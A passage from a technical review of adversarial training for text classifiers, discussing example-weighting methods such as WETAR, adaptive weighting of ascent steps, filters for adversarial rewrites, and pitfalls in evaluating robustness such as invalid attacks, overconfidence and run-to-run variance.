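Xu and colleagues describe the mixture inconsistently. In the main text, they attack half the clean validation texts and add the results, which would leave two-thirds of the set clean. In the appendix, only half of each validation batch is clean. On SST-2 and AG News, they use 256 validation texts for every 32 training texts. They estimate that training this way takes about three times as much computation as ordinary training.

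Xu and colleagues don't describe any check on the labels of the adversarial validation examples, although these examples determine which training texts count. If TextFooler has turned a positive review into a negative one, WETAR will give more weight to training texts that push the classifier towards the wrong answer. This could become more common in the dynamic version, because a more robust classifier takes larger changes to fool. Xu and colleagues saw robustness drop near the end of some dynamic runs, and they suggest that the adversarial examples had moved too far from the originals.

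### WETAR's results

The table includes a combined version, for which Xu and colleagues added TextFooler's rewrites to the training set. The last two columns of the rows for ordinary training show the result of plain augmentation. A dash means the paper does not report the figure.

| Dataset and method | Clean | Under TextFooler | Clean, with augmentation | Under TextFooler, with augmentation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
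| SST-2, ordinary training | 93.2 | 5.6 | 89.5 | 17.8 |
| SST-2, WETAR static | 92.9 | 26.2 | – | 36.4 |
| SST-2, WETAR dynamic | 93.4 | 29.6 | – | 49.4 |
| AG News, ordinary training | 94.3 | 19.6 | 94.6 | 41.1 |
| AG News, WETAR static | 94.1 | 47.7 | – | 55.5 |
| AG News, WETAR dynamic | 94.2 | 54.4 | – | 58.4 |
| MR, ordinary training | 87.2 | 8.3 | 85.1 | 14.3 |
| MR, WETAR static | 86.6 | 30.4 | – | 33.3 |
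| MR, WETAR dynamic | 86.2 | 24.9 | – | 25.9 |

Without augmentation, WETAR makes the classifier much harder to fool and barely changes clean accuracy. On SST-2, the dynamic version beats augmentation by 3.9 points on clean text and 11.8 under TextFooler. The largest loss of clean accuracy in the table is one point, on MR. Xu and colleagues think the dynamic version does worse on MR because the small dataset gives it too few training steps to settle.

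The gains also carry over to other attacks. On MR, augmenting the training data with BERT-Attack's rewrites gave 24.1% accuracy under BERT-Attack but only 8.6% under TextFooler. Static WETAR with BERT-Attack examples in the validation set gave 32.4% under BERT-Attack and 32.1% under TextFooler. Both versions of WETAR kept at least 22.6% accuracy under TextFooler, whichever of three attacks supplied the validation examples.

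WETAR also made classifiers more robust when the validation set contained only clean text, which surprised Xu and colleagues. They suggest that the weights stop the classifier from overfitting to the training set. If so, part of the benefit doesn't come from choosing examples that help against attacks. Random weights with the same share of zeros would be a useful control, but the paper doesn't include one.

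Many examples received zero weight, and the largest weights tended to go to examples whose internal representations were close to the other class.

### The missing figure for adversarial training examples

Only the combined version weights adversarial training examples, so only it could reduce the influence of harmful ones. It improved accuracy under TextFooler on all three datasets, by up to 19.8 points for dynamic WETAR on SST-2. But Xu and colleagues don't report its clean accuracy, so their results don't show whether the weights prevent the 3.7-point loss that augmentation caused on SST-2.

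The combination's usefulness depends on its clean accuracy on SST-2. If that matched the 93.4% of dynamic WETAR, the combination would be better at any rate of attack. If it fell to the 89.5% of plain augmentation, the combination would make fewer mistakes overall only when attackers altered more than about 16% of the texts. It would also help to know the weights the adversarial examples received, since a low average would suggest that WETAR was mostly filtering them out.

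### Small weights can lose their effect

A large network may eventually learn even an example with a very small weight. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, found that weights influence a deep network early in training, but that their effect fades as training continues if the network can separate the training data by class. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, explain this finding theoretically and extend the explanation to weights that the model learns during training.

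If a mislabelled rewrite has a weight of 0.01, the network must still fit it to bring the total loss close to zero, so the weight mainly delays the damage. With a weight of exactly zero, fitting the rewrite does not reduce the loss. Zhu and Rao found that BERT can memorise its adversarial training data, so a low weight may protect clean accuracy less than it seems to. WETAR's zero weights may therefore matter more than the differences between its positive weights.

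L2 regularisation, a penalty on large parameters, restored some of the effect of weighting in Byrd and Lipton's experiments, while dropout did not. *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025) reports the same result on CIFAR-10. WETAR uses a related penalty, weight decay, but at a strength of only one millionth.

Weights based on a validation set can also fail late in training. Zhang, Holtz and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Meta-Learning with Noisy Labels*, studied a method like that of Ren and colleagues and proved that it goes through three phases under certain conditions:

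- At first, the weights of correctly labelled examples rise to one and those of mislabelled examples fall to zero.
- The weights then stay there while the network learns the clean validation set.
- Once the validation loss is close to zero, its gradient is too small to guide the weights, and mislabelled examples can regain some influence.

In an experiment with handwritten digits, the weights of mislabelled images drifted slightly above zero in the last phase. WETAR could be more sensitive to this problem because it rescales the weights in every batch to add up to one, so even tiny, unreliable dot products become full-sized weights. New adversarial examples in the validation set might delay the problem by keeping the validation loss up.

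The proof covers very wide networks with two classes and assumes that gradients of the network's output are similar for inputs of the same class and opposed for inputs of different classes. Adversarial text probably breaks this assumption, because the classifier treats a positive review that fools it much like a negative one. If the validation set contains only clean examples, a correctly labelled adversarial rewrite could look like a labelling error and receive no weight. This is a good reason to include adversarial examples in the validation set when the training set contains them.

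### Weighting the ascent steps

*Adaptive Adversarial Training for Balancing Model Robustness and Standard Performance* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) also uses learned weights, but applies them to the ascent steps of embedding-space adversarial training. Every training text shares the same set of weights, so the method cannot weight a harmful example differently from the others.

They first varied the step size for PGD and FreeLB on SST-2 from 0.01 to 0.07. Larger steps made BERT more robust but lowered its clean accuracy, and training failed to converge when the steps were too large. PGD made BERT more robust than FreeLB did but lowered its clean accuracy more. In the main experiments, with a step size of 0.04, PGD lowered clean accuracy from 92.3% to 89.1%. Zheng and colleagues had found a gain of 0.4 points with two steps of 0.03, so the effect of PGD on clean accuracy seems to depend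 heavily on perturbation size.

### Splitting the adversarial loss

To explain the sweep, Zhu, Liu and colleagues approximate the adversarial loss with a Taylor expansion, which estimates a function near a point from its value and slope there. Let one ascent step be $\delta_t=\alpha g_t$, where $g_t$ is the gradient of the loss at the start of the step. To first order, the step raises the loss by $\delta_t^\top g_t$, which equals $\|\delta_t\|^2/\alpha$. Adding up $k$ steps gives

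$$L(X+\delta_1+\dots+\delta_k)\approx L(X)+\frac{1}{\alpha}\sum_{t=1}^{k}\|\delta_t\|^2$$

For example, if $\alpha=0.1$, the clean loss is 0.2 and the two gradients have lengths 1 and 1.2, then the steps have lengths 0.1 and 0.12. They raise the loss by 0.1 and 0.144, so the adversarial loss is about 0.44.

PGD trains on the loss after the last step, so each of the $k$ squared perturbations has a coefficient of 1. In FreeLB's average over all the steps, the first perturbation is part of all $k$ losses and the last is part of only one, so the coefficient of step $t$ is $(k-t+1)/k$. With three steps, PGD's coefficients are 1, 1 and 1, and FreeLB's are 1, 2/3 and 1/3. The clean loss has a coefficient of 1 in both methods. Summing the others gives a balance between clean and adversarial loss of 1 to $k$ for PGD and 1 to $(k+1)/2$ for FreeLB, or 1 to 3 and 1 to 2 in this case. That fits the finding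 that PGD is more robust and loses more clean accuracy. (The ratios compare coefficients only. If the steps are short, the adversarial part is small in both methods.)

The adaptive method trains the classifier on

$$L\Big(X+\beta\sum_{t=1}^{k}w_t\delta_t\Big),\qquad \sum_{t=1}^{k}w_t=1,\quad w_t\ge 0$$

With $\beta=k$ and equal weights, this is PGD. Training updates the weights $w_t$ to raise the loss and the classifier's parameters to lower it. Zhu, Liu and colleagues describe this as putting learnable weights on the clean and adversarial parts of the loss. However, $\beta$ sets the balance between those parts, and they fix it at $k$ for PGD and TAVAT and $(k+1)/2$ for FreeLB. The learned weights only divide the perturbation among the steps, and they are trained to make it as damaging as possible, not to protect clean accuracy.

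### What the approximation leaves out

The expansion ignores curvature, the change in the gradient along a step. Curvature matters most for large perturbations, which are the ones that lower clean accuracy in the sweep. The derivation also omits the projection that limits the perturbation and the rescaling of each gradient to a standard length. With rescaling, every step has length $\alpha$, so the formula would predict a rise of $k\alpha$ for every text. The correct first-order rise would be $\alpha$ times the sum of the gradient lengths, which varies between texts.

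Zhu, Liu and colleagues plotted the approximate loss against the actual PGD loss during training on SST-2 and found that they matched closely. This supports the formula for ordinary PGD at one setting. The adaptive method also assumes that the gradients stay the same when the weights shift the perturbation, which the plot does not test.

The clean and adversarial terms train the same parameters, so reducing one can change the other, even if the split between them is exact. This contradicts the claim by Zhu, Liu and colleagues that the clean term affects only clean accuracy and the adversarial term only robustness.

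### Results of adaptive adversarial training

The table shows BERT's accuracy with the original methods and after adding learned weights. In QNLI, the classifier decides whether a sentence contains the answer to a question.

| Dataset (clean accuracy after ordinary training) | Method | Clean, original → learned weights | Under TextFooler, original → learned weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (92.3) | PGD | 89.1 → 89.0 | 13.0 → 16.1 |
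| SST-2 | FreeLB | 92.2 → 91.6 | 10.0 → 15.7 |
| SST-2 | TAVAT | 91.4 → 91.5 | 11.9 → 18.5 |
| QNLI (90.6) | PGD | 87.0 → 87.9 | 11.3 → 16.8 |
| QNLI | FreeLB | 89.6 → 89.7 | 14.4 → 16.6 |
| QNLI | TAVAT | 91.5 → 91.0 | 12.6 → 18.5 |
| IMDB (91.2) | PGD | 90.4 → 90.6 | 26.3 → 27.1 |
| IMDB | FreeLB | 92.1 → 91.8 | 27.5 → 26.8 |
| IMDB | TAVAT | 91.5 → 92.1 | 27.4 → 25.7 |
| AG News (91.9) | PGD | 90.8 → 91.1 | 37.2 → 38.7 |
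| AG News | FreeLB | 91.2 → 91.1 | 32.3 → 32.1 |
| AG News | TAVAT | 92.2 → 91.7 | 39.7 → 37.3 |

Learned weights raised clean accuracy in six comparisons and lowered it in six, with an average change of almost exactly zero. The claim by Zhu, Liu and colleagues that their method improves robustness without sacrificing clean accuracy is true only relative to the original adversarial method. On SST-2, clean accuracy under PGD with learned weights was still 3.3 points lower than under ordinary training.

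Robustness against TextFooler rose in all six comparisons on SST-2 and QNLI, but fell in four of the six on IMDB and AG News. Zhu, Liu and colleagues suspect that longer texts are harder to defend because attackers can change more words. The TAVAT figures for QNLI may be unreliable, because three of them match SST-2 figures to two decimal places, which looks like a copying error.

The gains may also come partly from longer perturbations. In PGD, two steps of length 0.04 at right angles add up to a perturbation of length 0.057. If one of those steps gets all the learned weight, multiplying by $\beta=2$ gives a length of 0.08. Comparing the methods at the same perturbation length would show how much the weights contribute.

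Two newer relatives of BERT gave more encouraging results on SST-2. PGD lowered RoBERTa's clean accuracy from 95.1% to 94.3%, and learned weights brought it back to almost 95.0%. DeBERTa-v3's clean accuracy fell from 96.0% to 95.2% with PGD and rose to 95.8% with learned weights. Each recovery amounts to only five or six more sentences classified correctly, and accuracy under TextFooler rose by about half a point or less.

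Zhu, Liu and colleagues also added TextFooler's rewrites to the training data. PGD with learned weights then reached 92.7% clean accuracy and 52.5% accuracy under TextFooler on SST-2, compared with 89.0% and 16.1% without the rewrites. Clean accuracy rose with augmentation, unlike in Xu and colleagues' experiments. Zhu, Liu and colleagues report no run of ordinary PGD with the rewrites, so it is unclear whether the learned weights helped. They also warn that training on the rewrites exposes the classifier to the attacker's synonym lists, which could inflate the robustness result. Learning the weights added only 1% to 20% to the training time.

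### Example weighting in image classification

Researchers who weight adversarial images disagree about which ones should count more. *Geometry-aware Instance-reweighted Adversarial Training* gives more weight to images near the decision boundary, because they are easier to attack. Friendly adversarial training weakens the perturbations of images that cross the boundary easily. Ge, Li and colleagues tried to settle this in *Advancing Example Exploitation Can Alleviate Critical Challenges in Adversarial Training* by ranking images according to how confidently the network recognised their perturbed versions during training. They got the best trade-off by training less for robustness on the lowest-ranked images and more on the highest-ranked ones.

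Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Alignment*, also favour weaker perturbations for images near the decision boundary. Changing the perturbation strength for those images altered clean accuracy but barely affected robustness. Zhou, Yang and Wu, in *Combining Adversaries with Anti-adversaries in Training*, go further and train a small network to choose which images to perturb in the opposite direction, lowering the loss. They recommend this for images with wrong labels.

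Some of the reported robustness depends on the attack used to measure it. *Evaluating the Robustness of Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training* (2021) multiplied the network's scores by ten while searching for perturbations, and the attack succeeded noticeably more often. *One-vs-the-Rest Loss to Focus on Important Samples in Adversarial Training* (2022) found a similar weakness in another weighting method, MAIL. The attacks on WETAR also rely on the classifier's scores, so it would be worth testing WETAR with a different kind of search.

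These results may not carry over to text. An image that is easy to attack is usually still a valid example after the attack, but attacking a text may change its correct label. Giving more weight to texts that are easy to attack could therefore increase the influence of examples that a filter should remove.

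## Testing whether a filter works

A classifier trained on filtered adversarial examples can do better than one trained on all of them even if the filter removed the wrong ones. Filtering leaves fewer or milder adversarial examples, which may raise clean accuracy by itself. A small gain can also come from chance or from an attack that fails to find the classifier's mistakes.

### Which training runs to compare

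To show that a filter selects the right examples, a developer needs to train the same model with the same settings on at least four datasets.

| Training data | Purpose |
|---|---|
| Clean texts only | Shows whether adversarial training lowers clean accuracy at all |
| Clean texts and all the adversarial examples | Shows the result without a filter |
| Clean texts and the examples that pass the filter | Tests the method |
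| Clean texts and a random subset of the adversarial examples, as large as the filtered set | Shows the effect of using fewer adversarial examples |

Suppose clean accuracy is 93% after training on clean texts only and 90% after adding all the adversarial examples. A filter discards half of the adversarial examples, and clean accuracy rises to 91.5%, while accuracy under attack falls from 40% to 36%. If training with a random half instead gives the same two figures, the filter did no better than random selection, but if it gives 90.5% and 33%, the choice of examples mattered.

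The random subset should resemble the filtered set in other ways too, such as the share of each label and the number of distinct texts. TaeBench compared sets of equal size, but its unfiltered set probably contained many duplicates.

Methods that weaken examples need a different control. For FRAT, a developer could undo the last ascent step on randomly chosen texts, as often as FRAT does. Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024) used a similar control in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*. They compared latent adversarial training, which perturbs the vectors in an inner layer of the network, with random perturbations of the same size in that layer. This separates the effect of the adversarial direction from that of noise.

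Training on the rejected examples would also help test the filter. If the filter works, they should lower clean accuracy more than a random subset of the same size would.

A filter for adversarial rewrites should also beat random rewriting, which can work surprisingly well. In *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021) replaced up to 40% of the words in each training text without checking whether the rewrites fooled the classifier. They chose which words to replace by their gradients and picked the replacements at random from a list of similar words. The table compares this random rewriting with ordinary augmentation and with a method that makes new adversarial examples throughout training. Attack success is the share of attempted TextFooler attacks that changed the label.

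| Training method | AG News, clean | AG News, attack success | Yelp, clean | Yelp, attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.6 | 85.0 | 97.3 | 90.5 |
| Random substitutions | 94.8 | 52.4 | 97.1 | 29.8 |
| Augmentation with TextFooler | 94.3 | 56.2 | 96.7 | 95.1 |
| New adversarial examples during training | 92.8 | 34.5 | 95.9 | 59.5 |

Random substitutions beat augmentation on every measure here and took about a sixth of the time or less. But the comparison is uneven because the random method ran for 12 epochs with new substitutions in each batch, whereas augmentation used a fixed set of rewrites for two epochs. On Yelp, Hauser and colleagues also stopped the method in the last row before it had converged.

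### Comparing curves

Every kind of adversarial training has a setting that trades clean accuracy for robustness, such as the size of the perturbation or the share of adversarial texts. Varying that setting traces a curve, and one pair of clean and robust accuracies is a single point on it. A useful filter has to move the curve so that the classifier is more robust at the same clean accuracy.

With FRAT, PlugAT reached 92.6% clean accuracy and 20.8% accuracy under TextFooler, compared with 91.5% and 21.5% without it. Perhaps slightly shorter ascent steps would give PlugAT the same results without FRAT. In that case, FRAT would only have traded robustness for clean accuracy along PlugAT's existing tradeoff curve, and the developer could have skipped computing gradients for FRAT. Zheng and colleagues would have to train both versions with several step sizes to find out.

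Without any filter, a developer can also get intermediate results by sending each text at random to one of two trained classifiers. Ordinary training on SST-2 gave 92.5% accuracy on clean text and 4.9% under attack. Sending half the texts to that classifier and half to PlugAT without FRAT would give 92.0% on clean text. Under attack it should give at least the average, 13.2%, because an attacker who doesn't know which classifier will read a text can do no better than one who does. On a plot of clean accuracy against accuracy under attack, a filter is useless if its result falls below the straight line joining the results of these two classifiers. FRAT's published result is well above that line.

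Casper and colleagues plotted such trade-offs for a classifier that detects injuries in stories. The data come from *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (2022), in which Ziegler, Nix and colleagues trained classifiers to decide whether the last sentence of a short passage introduces an injury.

Casper and colleagues trained DeBERTa-v3-large on the ordinary passages, then trained it further with one of three kinds of perturbation: adversarial perturbations of word vectors, adversarial perturbations of the third of its 24 hidden layers, or random perturbations of that layer. They varied the perturbation limit and saved the classifier at several stages of each run. They then plotted each saved version's performance on ordinary passages (horizontal axis) and on adversarial passages that people had written for the earlier study (vertical axis). None of the three methods used such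 adversarial passages in training.

Both axes show ROC-AUC, the probability that the classifier gives a randomly chosen injurious passage a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. ROC-AUC doesn't depend on the threshold for calling a passage injurious.

Casper and colleagues compared the methods using the Pareto frontier, which consists of the points that no other point beats on both axes. Latent adversarial training pushed the frontier outward in the middle, where classifiers balance clean and robust performance, but not at the ends. It improved the area under the frontier by 1.1% more than perturbing word vectors did. The difference was 1.0% when the vertical axis measured how well the classifier had unlearned eight mislabelled passages, each planted 250 times in its earlier training data.

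These differences are small, and the method of comparison may exaggerate them. A frontier consists of the best points, so lucky runs count and unlucky ones drop out. Adding runs or saved versions can only push the frontier outward, so each method needs the same number of them. Casper and colleagues also chose the third layer after comparing clean and robust performance across layers, apparently in the same experiment, while training on word vectors involved no choice of layer. A study of filters should choose its settings on one set of attacked texts and plot its frontiers on another.

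### How much of FRAT's gain could be chance

FRAT's gain of 1.1 points in clean accuracy is about ten of the 872 sentences in the SST-2 development set. If the 872 are a random sample of all such sentences, the standard error of one accuracy is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}=\sqrt{\frac{0.926\times 0.074}{872}}\approx 0.009$$

or 0.9 percentage points. For the difference between two accuracies measured on separate samples, it would be about 1.3 points. The 95% interval would run from a loss of 1.4 points to a gain of 3.6.

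That interval is too wide because both versions labelled the same sentences. Most sentences are easy for both or hard for both, so they don't help measure the difference. McNemar's test uses only the sentences that exactly one version labels correctly. If FRAT has no effect, each of these is equally likely to favour either version. The table shows four ways to get a gap of ten sentences.

| Only correct with FRAT | Only correct without FRAT | Probability of a gap at least this large by chance |
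|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 0.2% |
| 15 | 5 | 4% |
| 20 | 10 | 10% |
| 30 | 20 | 20% |

The gain is statistically significant at the usual 5% level only if the two versions disagree on 20 sentences or fewer, about 2% of the set. Zheng and colleagues don't report the number of disagreements. Publishing each classifier's predictions would let anyone run this test.

A paired test does not account for randomness in training. The same method produces a slightly different classifier if the initial random values or the order of the texts change. If clean accuracy varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of 0.7 points, and a gap of 1.1 points is not unusual. Averaging five runs of each version reduces the standard error of the difference to 0.3 points.

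Such variation is realistic. *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (Raina, Tan and colleagues, 2024) reports clean accuracies for DeBERTa on Rotten Tomatoes (another name for MR) of 89.0 ± 0.3 with ordinary training and 88.2 ± 0.7 with PGD. The margins presumably show the spread between training runs. Accuracy under attack varied more. For example, one method scored 47.2 ± 5.0 under TextFooler. FRAT's drop of 0.7 points under TextFooler is therefore even less certain than its gain on clean text.

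Ziegler and colleagues trained 25 versions of each injury classifier, with five random starts and five learning rates, but kept only the one that missed the fewest injuries at a chosen strictness. That is a sensible way to build a good classifier, but reporting only one version doesn't show how much the results vary.

A larger test set also helps. If two classifiers disagreed on 3.4% of texts, as in the third row of the table, the standard error of the difference would be 0.6 points on SST-2 but only 0.12 on the 25,000 IMDB test reviews.

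### Fresh attacks and unfamiliar attacks

A stored set of adversarial examples gives every classifier the same test, but it mainly shows whether a new classifier repeats an old one's mistakes, while an attacker looks for new mistakes. The injury classifiers show how different results on a stored set can be from results under a new attack.

Ziegler and colleagues trained a baseline classifier on ordinary passages. They then added adversarial passages to the training data in three rounds, first from people working unaided, then from GPT-3 paraphrases of those passages, and finally from people using a tool that highlights important words and suggests replacements. The final classifier was robust to passages written to fool earlier versions. But contractors with the tool still found a passage that fooled it every 26 minutes on average, compared with 13 minutes for the baseline. Without the tool,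 they took 44 minutes for the final classifier and 20 for the baseline.

Time per successful attack is a useful measure when people do the attacking, provided the comparison is fair. Ziegler and colleagues assigned each contractor a random classifier every day without revealing which one, and spent about the same total time on each classifier. Other contractors then checked that the passages described injuries.

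For automatic attacks, the equivalent is to run the attack again on every trained classifier, which takes a lot of computing time. For this reason, Chiang and Lee attacked their main classifier only once, and they note that earlier papers on word-substitution attacks did the same.

Testing on newly generated adversarial examples still overstates a classifier's robustness if the classifier was trained on the same kind of attack. Raina and colleagues added examples from DeepWordBug, which edits characters, to their training data. PWWS and BAE instead replace words. PWWS takes the replacements from WordNet, a database of word meanings, and BAE takes them from BERT.

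| Attack | Accuracy after ordinary training | After augmentation with DeepWordBug |
|---|---|---|
| DeepWordBug | 20.1 | 37.4 |
| PWWS | 20.4 | 26.1 |
| TextFooler | 17.8 | 22.4 |
| BAE | 31.4 | 34.7 |

Accuracy rose by 17.3 points under the attack used in training and by 3.4 to 5.7 points under the others. Testing only with the training attack can also mislead a developer choosing between two methods. When Raina and colleagues changed the training to keep the classifier's scores for different labels further apart, accuracy fell by one point under DeepWordBug, the training attack, but rose by two to five points under the other three. Similarly, a filter that discards examples that protect only against the training attack could look worse than it is when tested with that attack alone.

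### The attack's limits change the size of the gain

TextFooler is meant to reject rewrites that differ too much from the original text. Hauser and colleagues found that it compares each new version with the previous one instead of with the original, so small changes can add up. They corrected this and then tightened the limits. The table shows the percentage of attacks that succeeded before and after training on random substitutions.

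| Minimum similarity of words | Minimum similarity of texts | AG News | Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | None | 88.8 → 55.6 | 91.4 → 38.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.88 | 25.0 → 16.1 | 49.2 → 13.7 |
| 0.7 | 0.85 | 22.5 → 10.8 | 42.6 → 10.3 |
| 0.7 | 0.90 | 11.6 → 7.1 | 25.2 → 7.8 |
| 0.8 | 0.90 | 7.5 → 4.5 | 11.1 → 2.9 |

The attack succeeded on 85.0% of AG News texts and 90.5% of Yelp reviews with the original, faulty comparison, so the check barely limited the attack.

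On AG News, training prevented 33 successes per 100 attempts in the first row but only three in the last, although the relative reductions were similar, at 37% and 40%. A filter's gain in percentage points therefore means little without the attack's limits, and a study should report more than one setting. Strict settings also require more test texts because fewer attacks succeed. Hauser and colleagues attacked samples of 1,000, so the last AG News result is based on about 71 successes without the training and 43 with it.

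### Test examples that no longer fit their labels

Some of the successful attacks in such a test may not be mistakes by the classifier. Jin and colleagues present TextFooler as an attack that preserves meaning and grammar, but Hauser and colleagues disagree. They showed people 100 substitutions from each of four attacks, with a few words of context, and asked whether each substitution preserved the meaning of the passage. Five people rated each substitution from 1 to 7, where 5 means "somewhat agree".

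| Attack | Average rating | Share of substitutions rated above 5 |
|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 3.47 | 24% |
| PWWS | 2.70 | 13% |
| BERT-Attack | 2.55 | 7% |
| BAE | 1.85 | 3% |

An attack usually changes several words, and Hauser and colleagues call it valid only if every change is valid. If $v$ is the share of valid substitutions and $p(i)$ the probability that an attack changes $i$ words, they estimate

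$$P(\text{valid attack})\approx\sum_i p(i)\,v^i$$

A TextFooler attack with one substitution would be valid 24% of the time, but one with three would be valid only 1.4% of the time. Averaged over the actual numbers of changes, an estimated 96% to 99% of successful attacks are invalid, depending on the attack method.

This probably underestimates the share of valid attacks, because the formula treats substitutions in the same text as independent. Some texts are easier to paraphrase than others, so valid substitutions are likely to cluster. At the extreme, if every attack changed three words and either all or none of its changes were valid, 24% of attacks would be valid instead of 1.4%. Hauser and colleagues argue that the formula overestimates the share, partly because people judge several changes together more severely than each one separately.

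Their standard is also stricter than a classifier needs, since a rewrite can lose some of its meaning and keep its label.

Chiang and Lee found a similar problem without asking for ratings. They sorted 26,600 words that PWWS had inserted into AG News texts. Only 20.2% were synonyms of the original word in the sense used in the text, while 75.4% were synonyms of it in a different sense. Some of the 75.4% may still be acceptable, since the intended sense was inferred by a program and may have been wrong, but such errors are unlikely to account for most of them.

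Invalid test examples can reverse the ranking of two training methods. Suppose an attack fools a classifier trained without the filter on 50 of 100 texts and one trained with it on 55, so the filter seems to have made the classifier less robust. People then read the successful rewrites and find that the correct label has changed in 10 of the 50 and 25 of the 55. The classifier trained without the filter made 40 real mistakes, and the one trained with it made 30. This could happen with any filter that removes examples with wrong labels, because the classifier learns to change its prediction when the meaning changes. The uncorrected score counts those changes as mistakes, so it favors a classifier that keeps its prediction even when the correct label has changed.

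Subtracting the invalid successes doesn't fully solve the problem, because the attack stopped when it found them and might have found a valid rewrite if it had continued. In the example, the filtered classifier's accuracy under valid attacks is between 45% and 70%, and the unfiltered one's is between 50% and 60%. To settle which is better, the attack would have to check each successful rewrite and keep searching when the true label has changed. The checker should not be the filter that selected the training data, because the filter's errors would then favour the filtered classifier.

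Keeping only the examples that fool a classifier can leave few with the intended label. Ziegler and colleagues discarded the GPT-3 paraphrases that their classifier recognised as injurious and had people label the rest. The labellers judged only 21% of these injurious. A developer who had assumed they were all injurious would have trained mostly on wrong labels.

Human labels are less certain on adversarial text too. In the test data, the first two contractors disagreed on 0.4% of ordinary passages and 10.2% of adversarial ones. Ziegler and colleagues obtained a third opinion when the first two disagreed, which is most useful on the adversarial passages.

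### When extreme confidence blocks the attack

Most attacks in this field use drops in the classifier's confidence to guide their search for adversarial examples. If confidence hardly changes, the search fails even though such examples exist.

Dividing a classifier's label scores $l_c$ by a temperature $T$ before the softmax changes the probabilities but not their order:

$$P(c)=\frac{\exp(l_c/T)}{\sum_i\exp(l_i/T)}$$

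Suppose the correct label's score is 4 points above that of the only other label, and a substitution reduces the lead to 3. At $T=1$, confidence falls from 98.2% to 95.3%, so the attacker knows that the substitution helped. At $T=0.1$, both probabilities are so close to 1 that 32-bit arithmetic rounds them to exactly 1. The attacker can't tell that the substitution helped, even though the classifier makes the same predictions as at $T=1$.

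Raina and colleagues made a DeBERTa classifier overconfident in this way. They also found that some adversarial training causes the same overconfidence unintentionally, because it uses gradient normalisation, which rescales the gradients during training. DDi-AT, a method from image classification, includes this step, and they added it to PGD.

To remove the effect, they looked for the temperature at which the classifier's probabilities best fit a labelled validation set, and ran the attack on the rescaled classifier. They then tested the resulting texts on the original classifier. The table shows its accuracy under attack on Rotten Tomatoes, before and after this calibration.

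| Classifier | Clean | TextFooler | PWWS | DeepWordBug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 89.0 | 17.8 | 20.4 | 20.1 |
| The same, made overconfident | 89.0 | 54.4 → 17.8 | 59.3 → 20.5 | 65.6 → 21.6 |
| DDi-AT | 87.9 | 56.5 → 18.4 | 61.1 → 23.1 | 66.7 → 22.9 |
| PGD with gradient normalisation | 88.6 | 58.0 → 17.7 | 64.5 → 25.2 | 67.0 → 25.7 |

Before calibration, all three overconfident classifiers seemed about three times as robust as the ordinary one, but calibration removed nearly all of the difference. PGD without gradient normalisation scored 19.9%, 26.7% and 26.1% under the three attacks, so the small remaining gains for PWWS and DeepWordBug are probably real.

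Extremely low confidence can also hinder an attack, and calibration was not enough to correct for it. An artificially underconfident classifier scored 32.2% under DeepWordBug before calibration and 31.5% after it. Searching for the temperature that made the attack most successful lowered the score to 22.0%. The search requires many more attacks, so Raina and colleagues recommend ordinary calibration as the minimum. Attacking the ordinary classifier and reusing the resulting texts against DDi-AT also exposed some of the false robustness, but less than calibration did.

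Filtering could cause the same problem. When a filter removes wrong labels, the remaining examples contradict each other less, so the training loss can fall closer to zero and the classifier may become more confident. The results for FADA, FRAT and WETAR under TextFooler would therefore be more convincing after calibration. High average confidence on attacked texts is an easy warning sign. The average was 86.0% for the ordinary classifier in the table and 99.9% for DDi-AT.

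### Measuring the damage on ordinary text

As with the moderation filter described earlier, clean accuracy is a poor measure for the injury classifiers. Ziegler and colleagues tested them on 100,033 ordinary passages, of which only 2,447 described an injury.

The classifiers screened sentences from a story-writing model, and missing an injury counted as a serious failure. Ziegler and colleagues therefore rejected any sentence whose estimated probability of injury exceeded about 0.2%. They chose the strictest threshold that human readers thought hardly lowered the quality of the accepted sentences.

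Each classifier trained on 166,210 passages. Whenever Ziegler and colleagues added adversarial passages, they removed as many ordinary ones at random.

| Training data | Missed injuries | False alarms on harmless passages |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary passages | 2 | 25.5% |
| With human-written attacks | 3 | 27.0% |
| With paraphrases as well | 2 | 27.8% |
| With tool-assisted attacks as well | 2 | 24.5% |

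The miss rates are almost equal, so the false-alarm rates are easy to compare. They differ by more than the sampling error. Adding the paraphrases led to about 2,200 more false alarms than the baseline, while the final classifier raised about 1,000 fewer. Because the changes go in both directions and each row reports only one selected classifier, they don't clearly show whether adversarial training helps or hurts.

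The misses are far too few to rank the classifiers. Two misses in 2,447 are consistent with a true miss rate anywhere from 0.01% to 0.3%. To compare them, a developer could use separate validation data to set a looser threshold for each classifier, so that each misses, say, 1% of injuries. Ziegler and colleagues also plotted misses against false alarms over a range of thresholds and found no meaningful difference between the classifiers.

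Holding the miss rate constant also prevents a shift in the scores from being mistaken for damage. If adversarial training raises every passage's score by the same amount, the classifier still ranks passages in the same order, but an unchanged threshold produces more false alarms. Raising the threshold by that amount removes the extra false alarms without a filter.

When both kinds of error matter equally, as in most sentiment tasks, the developer can simply report the error rate for each label. This would reveal a filter that biases the classifier towards one label by rejecting more positive rewrites than negative ones.

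The clean test should also include text from another source, because a drop in accuracy like FreeLB's on IMDB after training on SST-2 doesn't show up on the SST-2 test set. A label filter could cause a similar drop if its model was trained on the same dataset as the classifier, because it may favour rewrites that look typical of that dataset. Testing the filtered and random-subset classifiers on both sources would show whether this happens.
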